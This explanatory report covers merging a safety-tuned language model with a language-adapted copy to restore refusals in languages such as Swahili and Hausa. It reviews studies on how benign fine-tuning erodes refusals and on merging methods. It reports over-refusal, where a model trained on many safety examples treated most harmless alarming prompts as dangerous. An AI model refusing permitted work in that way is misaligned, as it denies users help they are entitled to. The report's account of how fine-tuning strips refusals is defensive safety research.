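# Merging models and swapping layers to combine safety training with non-English ability

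## Why training in a new language weakens refusals, and what combining weights means

Model merging builds one neural network by doing arithmetic on the weights (stored numbers) of two or more existing networks, without further training. Developers use it to combine skills that separate copies of a model have learned, such as safe behaviour and fluency in a language other than English.

Suppose a developer has a language model that reliably refuses harmful requests in English, and a copy of it, further trained on Swahili text, that writes good Swahili but answers harmful Swahili requests. The developer wants one model that writes good Swahili and refuses harmful requests. Training again on Swahili safety data could produce one, but most languages have very little such data, so people try combining the models' weights instead. The model that both copies come from is called the shared base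 model. The copy with further safety training is the safety expert, and the copy with further language training is the language expert.

### The parts of a model

A language model produces text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its weights are the numbers that determine each prediction, and the models discussed below have from under a billion to 70 billion of them. The weights are arranged in a stack of transformer layers, of which Llama-3.1-8B, a widely used open model from Meta, has 32. Each token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that each layer updates and passes to the next. A layer does this with two modules. The attention module carries information from earlier tokens to the current one, and the feed-forward module (or MLP) then transforms each token's hidden state separately.

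Fine-tuning means continuing to train a trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. This makes small changes to the weights so that the answers in that dataset become more likely. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common version that uses less compute, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

Models learn to refuse, or decline a request, from examples of refusals or from preference training. The best-known form of preference training is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) describes DPO as training on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Training adjusts the model directly to favour the preferred reply, without a separate model to score the answers. In safety training, the preferred reply is the refusal and the rejected one is the harmful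 answer. Although the procedure is not specific to English, the data is usually in English.

### Safety outside English

The imbalance between English and other languages begins in safety research. For *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops. They counted 118 English-only safety publications in 2024 and 35 that dealt with any other language, a gap of 83, up from five in 2020. They also found that, of 24 top-ranking chat models with a published system report, 20 offered wide multilingual support and five reported multilingual safety training and adversarial testing. Developers may have done work they did not report.

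The effect on behaviour varies a great deal by model. Krasnodębska and colleagues gave several open models 1,400 harmful prompts in each of 12 European languages and measured the share that drew an unsafe response. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was 0.6% in English, 2.3% in Polish, and about 34% in both Slovenian and Latvian. The 70-billion-parameter version lowered the last two figures to 7.4% and 5.6%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b never went above 2% in any language, so a wide gap is avoidable. But it almost always achieved this by returning the same stock English sentence whatever the language of the prompt, which is less useful to someone who asked in Slovenian.

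The same researchers then tested whether English preference data alone could close the gap. They ran DPO on versions of the two Llama models from which others had already removed most of the tendency to refuse. With English pairs only, the smaller model's average rate over six lower-resource languages fell from 59% to 3.3%, but the model also replied less often in the language of the prompt. Matching replies dropped by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The larger model kept to the prompt's language, but transfer was worse, with rates of 9.1% on average and 19.8% in Slovenian, against 0.8% and 1.5% after training on all 12 languages. The 12-language set held twelve times as many pairs, so quantity may account for some of that difference.

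Results from another model family support the same conclusion. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scored 23.4% on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful prompts, after safety training on high-resource languages alone.

Hidden states offer part of an explanation. Earlier work had found that refusal in chat models corresponds roughly to a single direction: average the hidden states over harmful prompts, subtract the average over harmless ones, and the difference is the refusal direction. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, computed it for English ($r^{en}$), computed the matching difference for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili ($r^{\ell}$), and measured how much of the first reappears in the second:

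$$\text{retained component} = \frac{r^{en} \cdot r^{\ell}}{r^{en} \cdot r^{en}} \times 100\%$$

Identical vectors score 100% and perpendicular ones score zero. In a mid-depth layer of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, 11 of the 12 language–model pairs scored below 10%, and several were negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%, compared with −7% in Mistral. These are correlations, and Oppong and colleagues concede that Amharic in particular splits into so many small tokens that this alone may distort the geometry.

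It is still unclear whether models lack a refusal mechanism in such languages or have one that doesn't activate. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* describes a mechanism that is present but fails to activate on Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa prompts. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) finds that refusal directions transfer between languages, but asymmetrically, depending on how effective safety training was in the source language. The question matters for merging because the weight changes in a safety expert trained in English are fitted to the hidden states that English prompts produce. If Hausa prompts produce very different hidden states, those changes may have little effect.

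*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found that most trace weaker safety in these languages to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, because safety-relevant knowledge stays concentrated in the languages that supplied most of the text. If that is right, a language expert might help safety a little by giving the model better representations of the language, but the evidence on fine-tuning is mostly less encouraging.

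A low unsafe-response rate before tuning can also be misleading, because it may reflect poor language ability. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a case study of Hausa, the untuned model refused all 500 harmful prompts. A judge model (a language model that labels responses) rated 96.2% of those refusals as low quality, and the same model was unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless prompts. Its Hausa was too weak to produce harmful answers, and teaching such a model Hausa removes that accidental protection.

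### How harmless training erodes refusals

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the data is harmless. Lemofouet and colleagues cite experiments by Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) in which safety-trained models became less safe after learning new languages, including artificial ones, from benign data alone.

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues measured the effect across languages in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026). They generated 1,000 harmless prompt–answer pairs in English, checked by hand that none touched on safety, and translated them into eight other languages. They used LoRA to fine-tune six small chat models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) on each version, then tested each resulting model on 440 harmful prompts, both in English and in the language it was fine-tuned in.

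After fine-tuning on Portuguese data, Google's Gemma-3-1B complied with 60.3% of harmful Portuguese prompts, up from 17.7%. With a gentler training setting, it still complied with 42.5%. The larger Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese prompts as before. Portuguese training also raised Gemma-3-1B's compliance with harmful English prompts from 30.2% to 72.0%. But training on the English version of the same dataset raised it to 65.5%, so a good part of the damage comes from fine-tuning itself and would happen without a new language.

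Not every model followed this pattern. Qwen3-0.6B complied with fewer harmful requests after training in almost every language, but it also answered fewer harmless ones, which suggests general decay more than improved safety. Llama-3.2-3B became more compliant on English prompts after every kind of training, but it became more compliant on prompts in the training language in only about half the cases.

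The simplest explanation is that harmless training data contains no refusals. Every example trains the model to answer, and fine-tuning changes whichever weights make answers more likely, including weights that refusals depend on. The training objective includes no penalty for weakening refusals.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, rewrote harmless instructions so that a safety-trained model became more inclined to refuse them, and paired each with its original helpful answer. Fine-tuning on these pairs shifted the model from refusing to complying, and the shift carried over to harmful requests. This happened only when the mismatch between the model's inclination and the training answer was large and the model could not resolve it through some narrow surface cue. Ordinary language data might meet both conditions by accident. A model that deflects most Hausa prompts,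 including harmless ones, learns from Hausa data to stop deflecting. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the Hausa case well.

The content and form of the training data also seem to matter. Harmless datasets weaken safety more when their internal representations resemble those of the earlier safety data, according to *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025). In the research that *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) summarises, lists, bullet points and mathematical formats are among the harmless examples that weaken safety most. Some of the rise in compliance may also come from models getting better at the new language. Hawkins and colleagues observe that before this training, models usually complied less in the local language than in English, possibly because they wrote that language less well.

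None of this lets a developer predict the damage in advance. Hawkins and colleagues tracked the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts inside each of the six models. English data moved it farthest in five of them, yet often changed compliance the least. In both Llama models, the smallest movements went with the largest rises in compliance, while in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, small movements went with extra refusals. Scores on a general-knowledge test were not consistently related to the change in safety either.

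### Task vectors and the shared base

Merging treats what a model learned in fine-tuning as a quantity that one can isolate and move. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced the term task vector for it: the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before,

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

Suppose a toy model has two weights, the first in layer 1 and the second in layer 2. The base model's weights are (0.50, −0.20). Language training moves one copy to (0.70, −0.10), so the language task vector is (0.20, 0.10). Safety training moves another copy to (0.45, −0.60), so the safety task vector is (−0.05, −0.40). A task vector that mainly carries the effect of safety training, like this second one, is called a safety vector.

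There are three ways to combine the experts:

- Averaging takes the midpoint of the two experts, weight by weight: (0.575, −0.35).
- Adding puts the safety vector on top of the language expert: (0.65, −0.50).
- Layer swapping takes some layers whole from one expert and the rest from the other, so that layer 1 from the language expert and layer 2 from the safety expert give (0.70, −0.60).

One formula covers them all. As *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) writes it, with slightly different symbols, a merged model is the base plus a scaled sum of task vectors:

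$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i$$

Averaging two experts sets both factors λ to 0.5, which halves each expert's weight changes but doesn't necessarily halve their effect on behaviour. When adding a safety vector, the developer keeps the language factor at 1 and chooses the safety factor. Swapping layers extends the formula by setting the factors separately for each layer, with 1 for one expert and 0 for the other.

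Such arithmetic generally does not yield a working model when the original models are unrelated. For example, two tiny networks might each have one input *x* and two internal units. The first network multiplies the input by 2 and then by 3 in its first unit, and its second unit has weights of zero. The second network has the same weights with the units swapped. Both output 6*x*. Averaging their weights makes each unit multiply by 1 and then by 1.5, so each contributes 1.5*x* and the merged network outputs 3*x*. The merged network gives the wrong answer because the original networks stored the same skill in different units.

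Copies of one base model start with every unit in the same role. Brief fine-tuning moves the weights only a little, and the copies tend to stay in a common region where interpolating between their weights also gives a working model. This pattern is empirical and not guaranteed, and long training on a new language can move a copy farther away. Weights can be added and subtracted whenever the architectures match, but a useful result generally requires a shared base. Swapping layers also depends on a shared base, because a layer needs hidden states arranged the way it learned to process them.

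Two further findings help explain why adding task vectors often works. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) shows that a model with two task vectors added has internal features close to the sum of the features that each vector produces alone. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) studied models that handle images and text, and identified weight disentanglement as the crucial property. When weights are disentangled, each task vector changes the model's behaviour only on its own task's inputs. Safety and language ability separate less cleanly than two image-recognition tasks would, because a harmful request in Swahili is an input for both vectors.

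## Preparing a language expert and a safety expert that can be merged

A merge's success depends largely on choices the developer makes when training the two experts. The first choice is which model to start both experts from.

### Choosing the shared base model

One option is to start from a raw pretrained model, which has learned to continue text but not to hold a conversation or turn down a request. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer via Model Merging* (Alexandrov, Raychev and colleagues, 2024) does this, adapting the raw versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B to Bulgarian and German. A raw model has few refusals for language training to erode, but the experts then have to supply everything a chat model does, including following instructions in the target language, and many languages have hardly any training examples for this. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only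 Target Unlabeled Language Data* (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier workaround: train the raw model on plain text in the new language, then add a "chat vector", the weights of the developer's chat model minus those of the raw model.

The other common choice of base is a chat model that already refuses harmful requests, at least in English. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (Shin and Hwang, 2026) used two, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Most of the safety training is then already in the shared weights, and the safety vector adds only a little more. The language task vector includes any damage that language training did to the existing refusals. Averaging the two experts halves that vector, including the damage, so the merged model may refuse more than the language expert did even if the safety expert contributed nothing. An easy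 way to check the safety expert's contribution is to average the language expert with the untouched base and compare the two merges.

A multilingual model with little safety training has the opposite problem. It already writes the target language, so the language expert needs less training and its weights change less, but the safety expert has to learn to refuse almost from scratch. In English, that takes surprisingly little data, as Bianchi's experiments below show. As with any other base model, it is an open question whether English refusals carry over to Hausa or Telugu, although they might do so better in a model that represents its languages more similarly.

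Whatever the choice, both experts must come from exactly the same checkpoint, meaning the same saved set of weights. Model names make this easy to get wrong, since the raw and chat versions of a model often differ by one word. Suppose the language expert came from the raw version and the safety expert from the chat version, and the developer measures both against the chat version. Then

$$\theta_{\text{lang}} - \theta_{\text{chat}} = \tau_{\text{lang}} - (\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{raw}})$$

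The term in brackets is the negative of all the chat and safety training. Averaging the two experts would remove half of that training, and the merge would run without an error because the weights have the same shapes.

### How far language training should go

Short instruction tuning trains the model on prompts and answers in the target language, usually tens of thousands. It preserves the chat format and changes the weights relatively little. Continued pretraining uses much larger amounts of plain text and teaches the model more of the language. Alexandrov and colleagues, for example, trained on about 82 billion tokens of Bulgarian and 17 billion of English and code.

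Plain text has a drawback when the starting point is a chat model. It lacks the chat template, the markers that show the model where the user's turn ends and its own begins. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, argue that fitting a chat model to this format puts its chat abilities at risk, and their results for Igbo show how the damage grows with the amount of text. They trained all the weights of the chat model OLMo 2 7B on 20 million tokens in one run and 200 million in another:

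| | Before | 20M tokens | 200M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-to-Igbo translation | 23.0 | 30.9 | 36.7 |
| Following English instructions | 0.675 | 0.645 | 0.369 |
| English safety score | 0.851 | 0.835 | 0.816 |

Higher is better in every row. The first tenth of the text accounted for more than half of the gain in translation and about a tenth of the loss in instruction-following.

A long run or a high learning rate (the size of each training step) also makes the later merge harder. First, large weight changes from one expert can outweigh small ones from the other. If language training raised a weight by 0.40 and safety training lowered it by 0.05, averaging would leave it 0.175 above the base, nearly erasing the safety change at that weight. Second, heavy training moves a model's hidden states away from the arrangement in the shared base, which swapped layers depend on.

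Both arguments are inferences from how weights and layers work. The closest measurement is from Alexandrov and colleagues, who found that learning and forgetting both rose strongly with the total size of the weight change. They did not merge the resulting models with a safety expert.

### Limiting the damage while training

Other researchers had already alternated training and merging for other purposes. Alexandrov and colleagues applied the idea to language adaptation in a method called Branch-and-Merge. They split the training text into slices, eight for Bulgarian, and trained two copies of the model in parallel, each on its own slice. They then merged the copies and started the next pair from the merged model.

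Statistically, each copy's task vector is the ideal change plus noise from its slice, $\tau_i = \tau^* + \epsilon_i$. Averaging $K$ copies keeps $\tau^*$ and shrinks the expected noise by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$, provided the errors are independent and centred on zero. Training in parallel also means fewer consecutive steps, so the model ends up closer to where it began.

Here is how this compared with ordinary training, and with ordinary training at half the learning rate, for Llama-3-8B in Bulgarian:

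| Training method | Bulgarian average | English average | Loss on English text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2 | 63.9 | 2.042 |
| Standard | 53.1 | 64.8 | 2.138 |
| Half learning rate | 52.6 | 65.1 | 2.098 |
| Branch-and-Merge | 53.4 | 66.2 | 2.097 |

The last column measures forgetting, and lower is better. Halving the learning rate and merging each cut the weight change to about 66% of the standard run's. They reduced forgetting about equally, but merging lowered the Bulgarian score less. The differences in Bulgarian are under a point, and the choice of English data had a larger effect. With Mistral-7B, standard training reached a Bulgarian average of 43.7 when the added English was generic web text and 52.2 when it was a larger, curated mix that included code and instructions.

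They also tried the method on instruction tuning, which is the experiment closest to this report's subject. They trained one copy of the model on Bulgarian instructions and another on English ones. The merged model scored 57.0 in Bulgarian and 70.0 in English, compared with 56.0 and 67.7 for one model trained on all the data together. So two experts in different languages can be merged without hurting performance in either language, at least when they share a base model and are tested on knowledge and reasoning. The benchmarks did not include harmful requests.

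Source-shielded updates, the method of Yamaguchi and colleagues, protect selected weights during training instead. The developer first runs about 500 English examples through the chat model and scores each weight by its size multiplied by the strength of the input it usually receives:

$$s_{ij} = |\theta_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

Here $j$ indexes the input features of a weight matrix, and column $j$ contains the weights that multiply feature $j$. The method adds up the scores in each column, freezes the half of the columns with the highest totals, and trains everything else on the new language. Scoring took about 95 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter model.

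Unlike Alexandrov's group, they measured safety, using a suite of English tests on which a higher score is safer. Averaged over five target languages, full training lowered the 7B model's score from 0.851 to 0.797, while shielded training left it at 0.850. The 13B model's score fell from 0.821 to 0.737 with full training and to 0.805 with shielding. Freezing columns at random recovered about 70% of the difference between full and shielded training in both models, so much of the safety benefit seems to come from changing fewer weights. Choosing the right columns made a bigger difference to chat ability than to safety.

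All of these safety scores are for English prompts. The Hausa model still refused harmful requests in English, but nobody tested it with harmful requests in Hausa, so we don't know how it would respond to them.

Yamaguchi and colleagues are sceptical of merging and write that repairs made after training largely fail to prevent forgetting. But they base this on earlier work, and their own comparison includes no merged models. They also suggest combining merging with column freezing. This makes sense because the language task vector is exactly zero in a frozen column, so a safety vector added later doesn't conflict with any language update there.

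### When the language expert has a new vocabulary

A tokenizer designed mainly for English splits words in other scripts into many small pieces, so developers sometimes add tokens for the new language before continuing pretraining. This makes the model faster and often better in that language, but harder to merge.

A model stores one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. In Llama-3.1-8B, this table has 128,256 rows of 4,096 numbers, and a second table of the same shape turns the final hidden state into a prediction. If the language expert gains 10,000 tokens, its tables have 138,256 rows while the safety expert's still have 128,256, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. The usual solution is to merge only the transformer layers and take both tables from the language expert, or to merge the rows for tokens that both models share.

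Neither fix makes the models fully compatible. Swahili text is now split into different tokens from those the safety expert saw in training, and only the language expert has learned the embedding rows for them. Replacing the vocabulary is worse than extending it if the new vocabulary happens to be the same size, because the merge then runs without an error and averages the embeddings of unrelated tokens.

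Adding tokens also makes forgetting more likely. Yamaguchi and colleagues (2024) warn that a chat model given new tokens and trained on plain text may lose its chat abilities, and propose restoring them with information from the original chat model. They report that this makes the model's safety competitive with that of the chat-vector method. If the existing tokenizer handles the target language tolerably, keeping it is much simpler.

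### Training the safety expert

The safety expert needs far less data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) took 2,000 hostile questions from an Anthropic dataset, had GPT-3.5-turbo turn them into instructions and write safe replies, and checked the replies by hand. Most were refusals. They then fine-tuned raw models on 20,000 ordinary English instructions plus 100 to 2,000 of these safety examples. Without safety examples, LLaMA-7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions they inspected.

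Harmfulness started to fall with the first 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. Scores on standard English benchmarks barely changed. LLaMA-13B and Falcon-7B behaved similarly. A model trained on harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions more often than one trained on such instructions. Because refusals carried over imperfectly between phrasings in the same language, it is risky to count on them carrying over to another language.

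Training on too many safety examples caused over-refusal. Bianchi and colleagues gave each model 50 harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples treated more than half of the prompts as dangerous. Fifty prompts give only a rough estimate, but over-refusal clearly rose with the amount of safety data. The researchers suspect that the training set had too few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and adding some would be the obvious remedy.

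Later work has the same problem. Shin and Hwang trained their safety expert on the same 2,000 examples, and none of the four benchmarks they used includes harmless prompts that look harmful. A developer can give an overcautious expert a smaller factor in the merge, but this may also weaken the refusals they want. How well the expert merges may also depend on whether it was trained on examples of refusals or with DPO.

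### Checks before merging

The quickest check is to list the name and shape of every tensor (block of weights) in both experts and the shared base. Any difference needs an explanation, and a common cause is a training script that added a single padding token. If an expert was trained with LoRA, its added weights need to be folded into the original matrices before this check.

Models with matching shapes can still have different tokenizers, so it is worth running the same few hundred English and target-language sentences through each tokenizer and comparing the token IDs. The chat templates should match as well. If the safety expert learned to refuse under one set of turn markers and the merged model runs with another, the merged model may lose some of those refusals. Bianchi and colleagues trained with the plain-text prompt format of Alpaca, an early instruction-tuning project at Stanford,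 so anyone reusing their examples on a newer chat model should rewrite them in that model's template.

Next comes the size of each expert's weight change. For module $m$ of layer $l$, Shin and Hwang compute

$$n_{l,m} = \frac{\lVert \theta_{l,m}^{\text{expert}} - \theta_{l,m}^{\text{base}} \rVert_2}{\lVert \theta_{l,m}^{\text{base}} \rVert_2}$$

They use the ratio to choose which modules to swap, but it works equally well for checking the experts. A ratio of zero everywhere means that someone saved the wrong file. If the language expert's ratios are many times the safety expert's, plain averaging is likely to favour the language changes. Very large ratios throughout suggest that the expert came from a different base. No established threshold separates a safe ratio from a bad one.

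An ordinary computer without a graphics card can do the merge, because a program can read one tensor at a time from disk, and the largest in Llama-3.1-8B is about one gigabyte. Loading whole models takes more memory. At 16 bits, each weight takes two bytes, so a model with 8 billion parameters occupies 16 gigabytes and two occupy 32. Computing task vectors also requires the shared base, which brings the total to 48 gigabytes, and keeping the merged model in memory brings it to 64.

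The last check is to measure the unsafe-response rates of both experts and their shared base in the target language. The language expert's rate shows how much there is to repair. In Shin and Hwang's tests, for example, Korean training raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rate from 37.8% to 57.9%. The safety expert's rate indicates roughly how much there is to transfer. Their Llama safety expert, trained only on English, scored 11.8% in Korean, which is promising. Their Qwen3-8B safety expert scored 1.9% in English but 75.8% in Swahili, slightly worse than its base model's 72.9%. None of their merges of this expert with the Swahili language expert scored below 73%, although the language expert's better Swahili could in principle have made the English refusals take effect.

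## Averaging whole models: linear, SLERP, TIES and DARE merging

Once both experts pass these checks, the developer needs a rule for combining their weights. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source library that runs the four most common rules from a short configuration file, so the developer can switch between them by editing a few lines. However, the rules can affect the same safety training very differently.

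Suppose a model has only four weights, and training changed them like this:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language task vector | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Safety vector | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.05 |

Safety training moved weights 2 and 3 the most, so assume that refusals depend mainly on those two.

### Linear averaging

Linear merging gives each model a share $\alpha_i$, multiplies its weights by that share and adds the results:

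$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \sum_i \alpha_i \theta_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

Because the shares add up to 1, the merge keeps the common base model at full strength and shrinks only the task vectors. By default, MergeKit rescales the shares to add up to 1. With that option off and both shares set to 1, the merge would count the base twice and almost certainly produce a broken model.

Merging with equal shares changes the four weights by (0.45, −0.1, −0.15, 0.125). Weight 3 shows dilution. Its safety change of −0.4 shrinks to −0.2 because the safety expert has only half the share, and the language expert's small opposite change brings it to −0.15. Weight 2 shows a sign conflict. Safety training raised it by 0.3 and language training lowered it by 0.5, so the merged weight ends up 0.1 below the base, which is worse for refusals than leaving it unchanged.

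A larger safety share helps with both problems but preserves less of the language training. Weight 2 moves in the safety direction only when the safety share exceeds 0.625. At 0.7, the changes are (0.31, 0.06, −0.25, 0.095), and the largest language change loses more than 60% of its size. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, saw this trade-off when they merged a safety expert with a general-purpose one across six languages. Raising the safety share reduced harmful responses but also lowered general performance.

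### Spherical interpolation

The average of two vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the average of their lengths. Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) avoids this shortening by moving along an arc instead of a straight line. It measures the angle $\Omega$ between the two models' weights, treated as long vectors, and combines them as

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = a\,\theta_1 + b\,\theta_2, \qquad a = \frac{\sin((1-t)\Omega)}{\sin \Omega}, \quad b = \frac{\sin(t\Omega)}{\sin \Omega}$$

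The merge returns the first model when $t$ is 0 and the second when $t$ is 1. Goddard and colleagues justify SLERP by saying that models along the arc often have lower loss (prediction error) than models along the straight line.

In the example, the two task vectors are about 102° apart, so SLERP at $t = 0.5$ would multiply each by 0.79 instead of 0.5, giving (0.71, −0.16, −0.24, 0.20). Each change is 58% larger than with plain averaging. This reduces dilution but moves weight 2 even farther in the wrong direction.

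Standard SLERP, however, works on the full weights, where it barely differs from averaging because both experts consist mostly of the same base. If each expert moved away from the base by 5% of the base's length, in perpendicular directions, the angle between the experts would be about 4°, and the SLERP midpoint would be only 0.06% longer than the plain average. At such small angles, $a$ and $b$ are almost exactly $1-t$ and $t$.

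The one direct comparison in Goddard and colleagues' paper fits this. They merged the chat version of Llama-2-7B with Meditron-7B, the same base model trained further on medical text. The linear and SLERP merges scored within half a point of each other on all six benchmarks.

Aakanksha and colleagues nevertheless found SLERP better than linear merging at balancing safety and general performance. But their SLERP merges also varied the merge ratio with layer depth, while their linear merges did not. I suspect the varying ratios account for most of the difference in results.

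### Ratios that vary with depth

MergeKit accepts a list of values instead of a single share and interpolates between them from the first layer to the last. If the list for the safety share is [0, 0.5, 1], the first layer comes entirely from the language expert, the middle of the model is an equal blend, and the last layer comes entirely from the safety expert. A quarter of the way through the layers, the safety share is about 0.25.

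If the four example weights sit in four successive layers with safety shares of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, the merged changes are (0.8, −0.23, −0.23, 0.05). Weight 1 keeps its whole language change, and weight 3 keeps more of its safety change than under equal averaging. Reversing the shares gives (0.1, 0.03, −0.07, 0.2), which nearly erases the changes on the two weights that refusals depend on.

A list is easy to reverse by accident. According to the documentation of Arcee's *mergekit*, SLERP at $t = 0$ returns the model set as `base_model` in the configuration. Despite the name, this should be one of the two experts, since naming their shared base would leave an expert out of the merge. Comparing the merged model's first and last layers with those of each expert will reveal a reversed list.

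The library can also apply separate lists to attention and feed-forward modules. This flexibility makes the search much larger, because even three positions with five possible values each give 125 merges.

### TIES

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, set out to reduce both dilution and sign conflict. The name stands for "trim, elect sign and merge", and the method works on task vectors:

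1. Trim: in each task vector, keep the largest $k$% of changes by absolute size and set the rest to zero. Call the result $\hat\tau_i$.
2. Elect a sign: for each weight $p$, add the trimmed changes and take the sign of the total, $\gamma^p = \text{sgn}\left(\sum_i \hat\tau_i^p\right)$.
3. Merge: average only the changes that have the elected sign, ignoring zeros.

If $A^p$ is the set of models whose change to weight $p$ has the elected sign, the last step and the final model are

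$$\tau_{\text{merged}}^p = \frac{1}{|A^p|}\sum_{i \in A^p} \hat\tau_i^p, \qquad \theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\tau_{\text{merged}}$$

With $k$ at 50%, the language vector in the example becomes (0.8, −0.5, 0, 0) and the safety vector becomes (0, 0.3, −0.4, 0). Their sum is (0.8, −0.2, −0.4, 0), so the elected signs for weights 1 to 3 are plus, minus and minus. Weight 4 has no change left to merge. With $\lambda = 1$, the result is (0.8, −0.5, −0.4, 0), which keeps the full safety change on weight 3 but drops the one on weight 2.

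With only two experts there can be no majority, so wherever their changes conflict, the merge keeps the larger one and discards the other. In most conflicts it will therefore keep the change from the expert with larger changes overall, which is often the language expert. Trimming doesn't correct this, since it keeps the same percentage of each vector regardless of size. A developer can scale up the safety vector before the election. Doubling it would turn the 0.3 on weight 2 into 0.6, enough to outweigh −0.5, but the merge would then discard that language change.

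Aakanksha and colleagues' paper gives different formulas for TIES. They count signs without regard to size and average the sizes of all the changes, including those that disagree with the chosen sign. Applied to the trimmed example, they give (0.4, 0, −0.2, 0), since one plus and one minus cancel on weight 2. The formulas are probably just a simplified description, because the team ran its merges with MergeKit.

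Yadav and colleagues tested trimming on eleven models, each trained for a specific task such as sentence completion or working out what a pronoun refers to. The models performed about as well with only the largest 20% of their changes as with all of them. Reversing the signs of the largest 20 or 30% badly damaged performance, while reversing the rest had little effect. But if refusals, unlike these tasks, depend on many small changes, trimming could remove much of what makes a model refuse.

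TIES works much better when it elects the right signs. When Yadav and colleagues used it to merge the eleven models, the average score was 66.4. Using the signs from a model trained on all eleven tasks together raised the score to 72.0, close to that model's own 73.1. Training such a model makes merging pointless, but signs from a rough version trained on 32 examples per task still raised the score to 67.7. A developer with a few dozen safety examples in Swahili could try the same method.

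Yadav and colleagues found sign conflicts even between models trained on the same task, and suspect that different sets of weights can produce the same skill. A sign conflict therefore doesn't prove that safety and language ability interfere with each other. TIES helps less when there are few models to merge. With two tasks, TIES and simple addition of task vectors both kept nearly all of the original accuracy, while plain averaging lost about 10%.

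### DARE

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, introduced DARE, short for "drop and rescale". It discards each change in a task vector with probability $p$ and divides the surviving changes by $1-p$:

$$\hat\tau = \frac{(1-m)\odot\tau}{1-p}, \qquad m \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p)$$

Here $m$ is a random list of ones and zeros, with a one for each change to drop, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. DARE only prepares the task vectors. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024) notes that developers then usually combine them by scaled addition (DARE-Linear) or TIES (DARE-TIES).

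At a drop rate of 50%, surviving changes double. Suppose the random draw keeps weights 1 and 4 of the language vector, giving (1.6, 0, 0, 0.4), and weights 2 and 3 of the safety vector, giving (0, 0.6, −0.8, 0). Their average is (0.8, 0.3, −0.4, 0.2). By luck, no changes conflict, and every large change survives at its original size except the language change on weight 2.

If the draw had kept weights 1 and 4 of the safety vector instead, the average would be (0.9, 0, 0, 0.25). The merged model would lose both of the changes that refusals depend on, which happens in one draw in four.

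Such bad luck matters less in a real model, where each number in a hidden state depends on thousands of weights. Rescaling leaves the expected value of every change the same, so the random gains and losses mostly cancel. The variance of each change, a measure of the noise that dropping adds, is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\tau^j) = (\tau^j)^2 \,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $j$ numbers the weights. The fraction is 1 at a drop rate of 50%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. The noise also grows with the size of the original change, so DARE should suit lightly trained experts better than heavily trained ones.

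Yu and colleagues' experiments support this. When they dropped 90% of the changes in a 7-billion-parameter maths model and rescaled the rest, its hidden states kept a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the originals (1 means the same direction). Without rescaling, the similarity fell to about 0.68. Larger models still worked with more of their changes dropped. At 99%, the 70-billion-parameter version still performed well, while the 7- and 13-billion versions failed.

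All of these were short fine-tunes, in which most weights changed by less than 0.002. After continued pretraining, changes can reach about 0.03. One coding model in the study was built from Code Llama, which is Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens. When Yu and colleagues measured the coding model's weight changes relative to Llama 2 and dropped 10% of them, its score on a standard coding test fell from 63.4 to zero.

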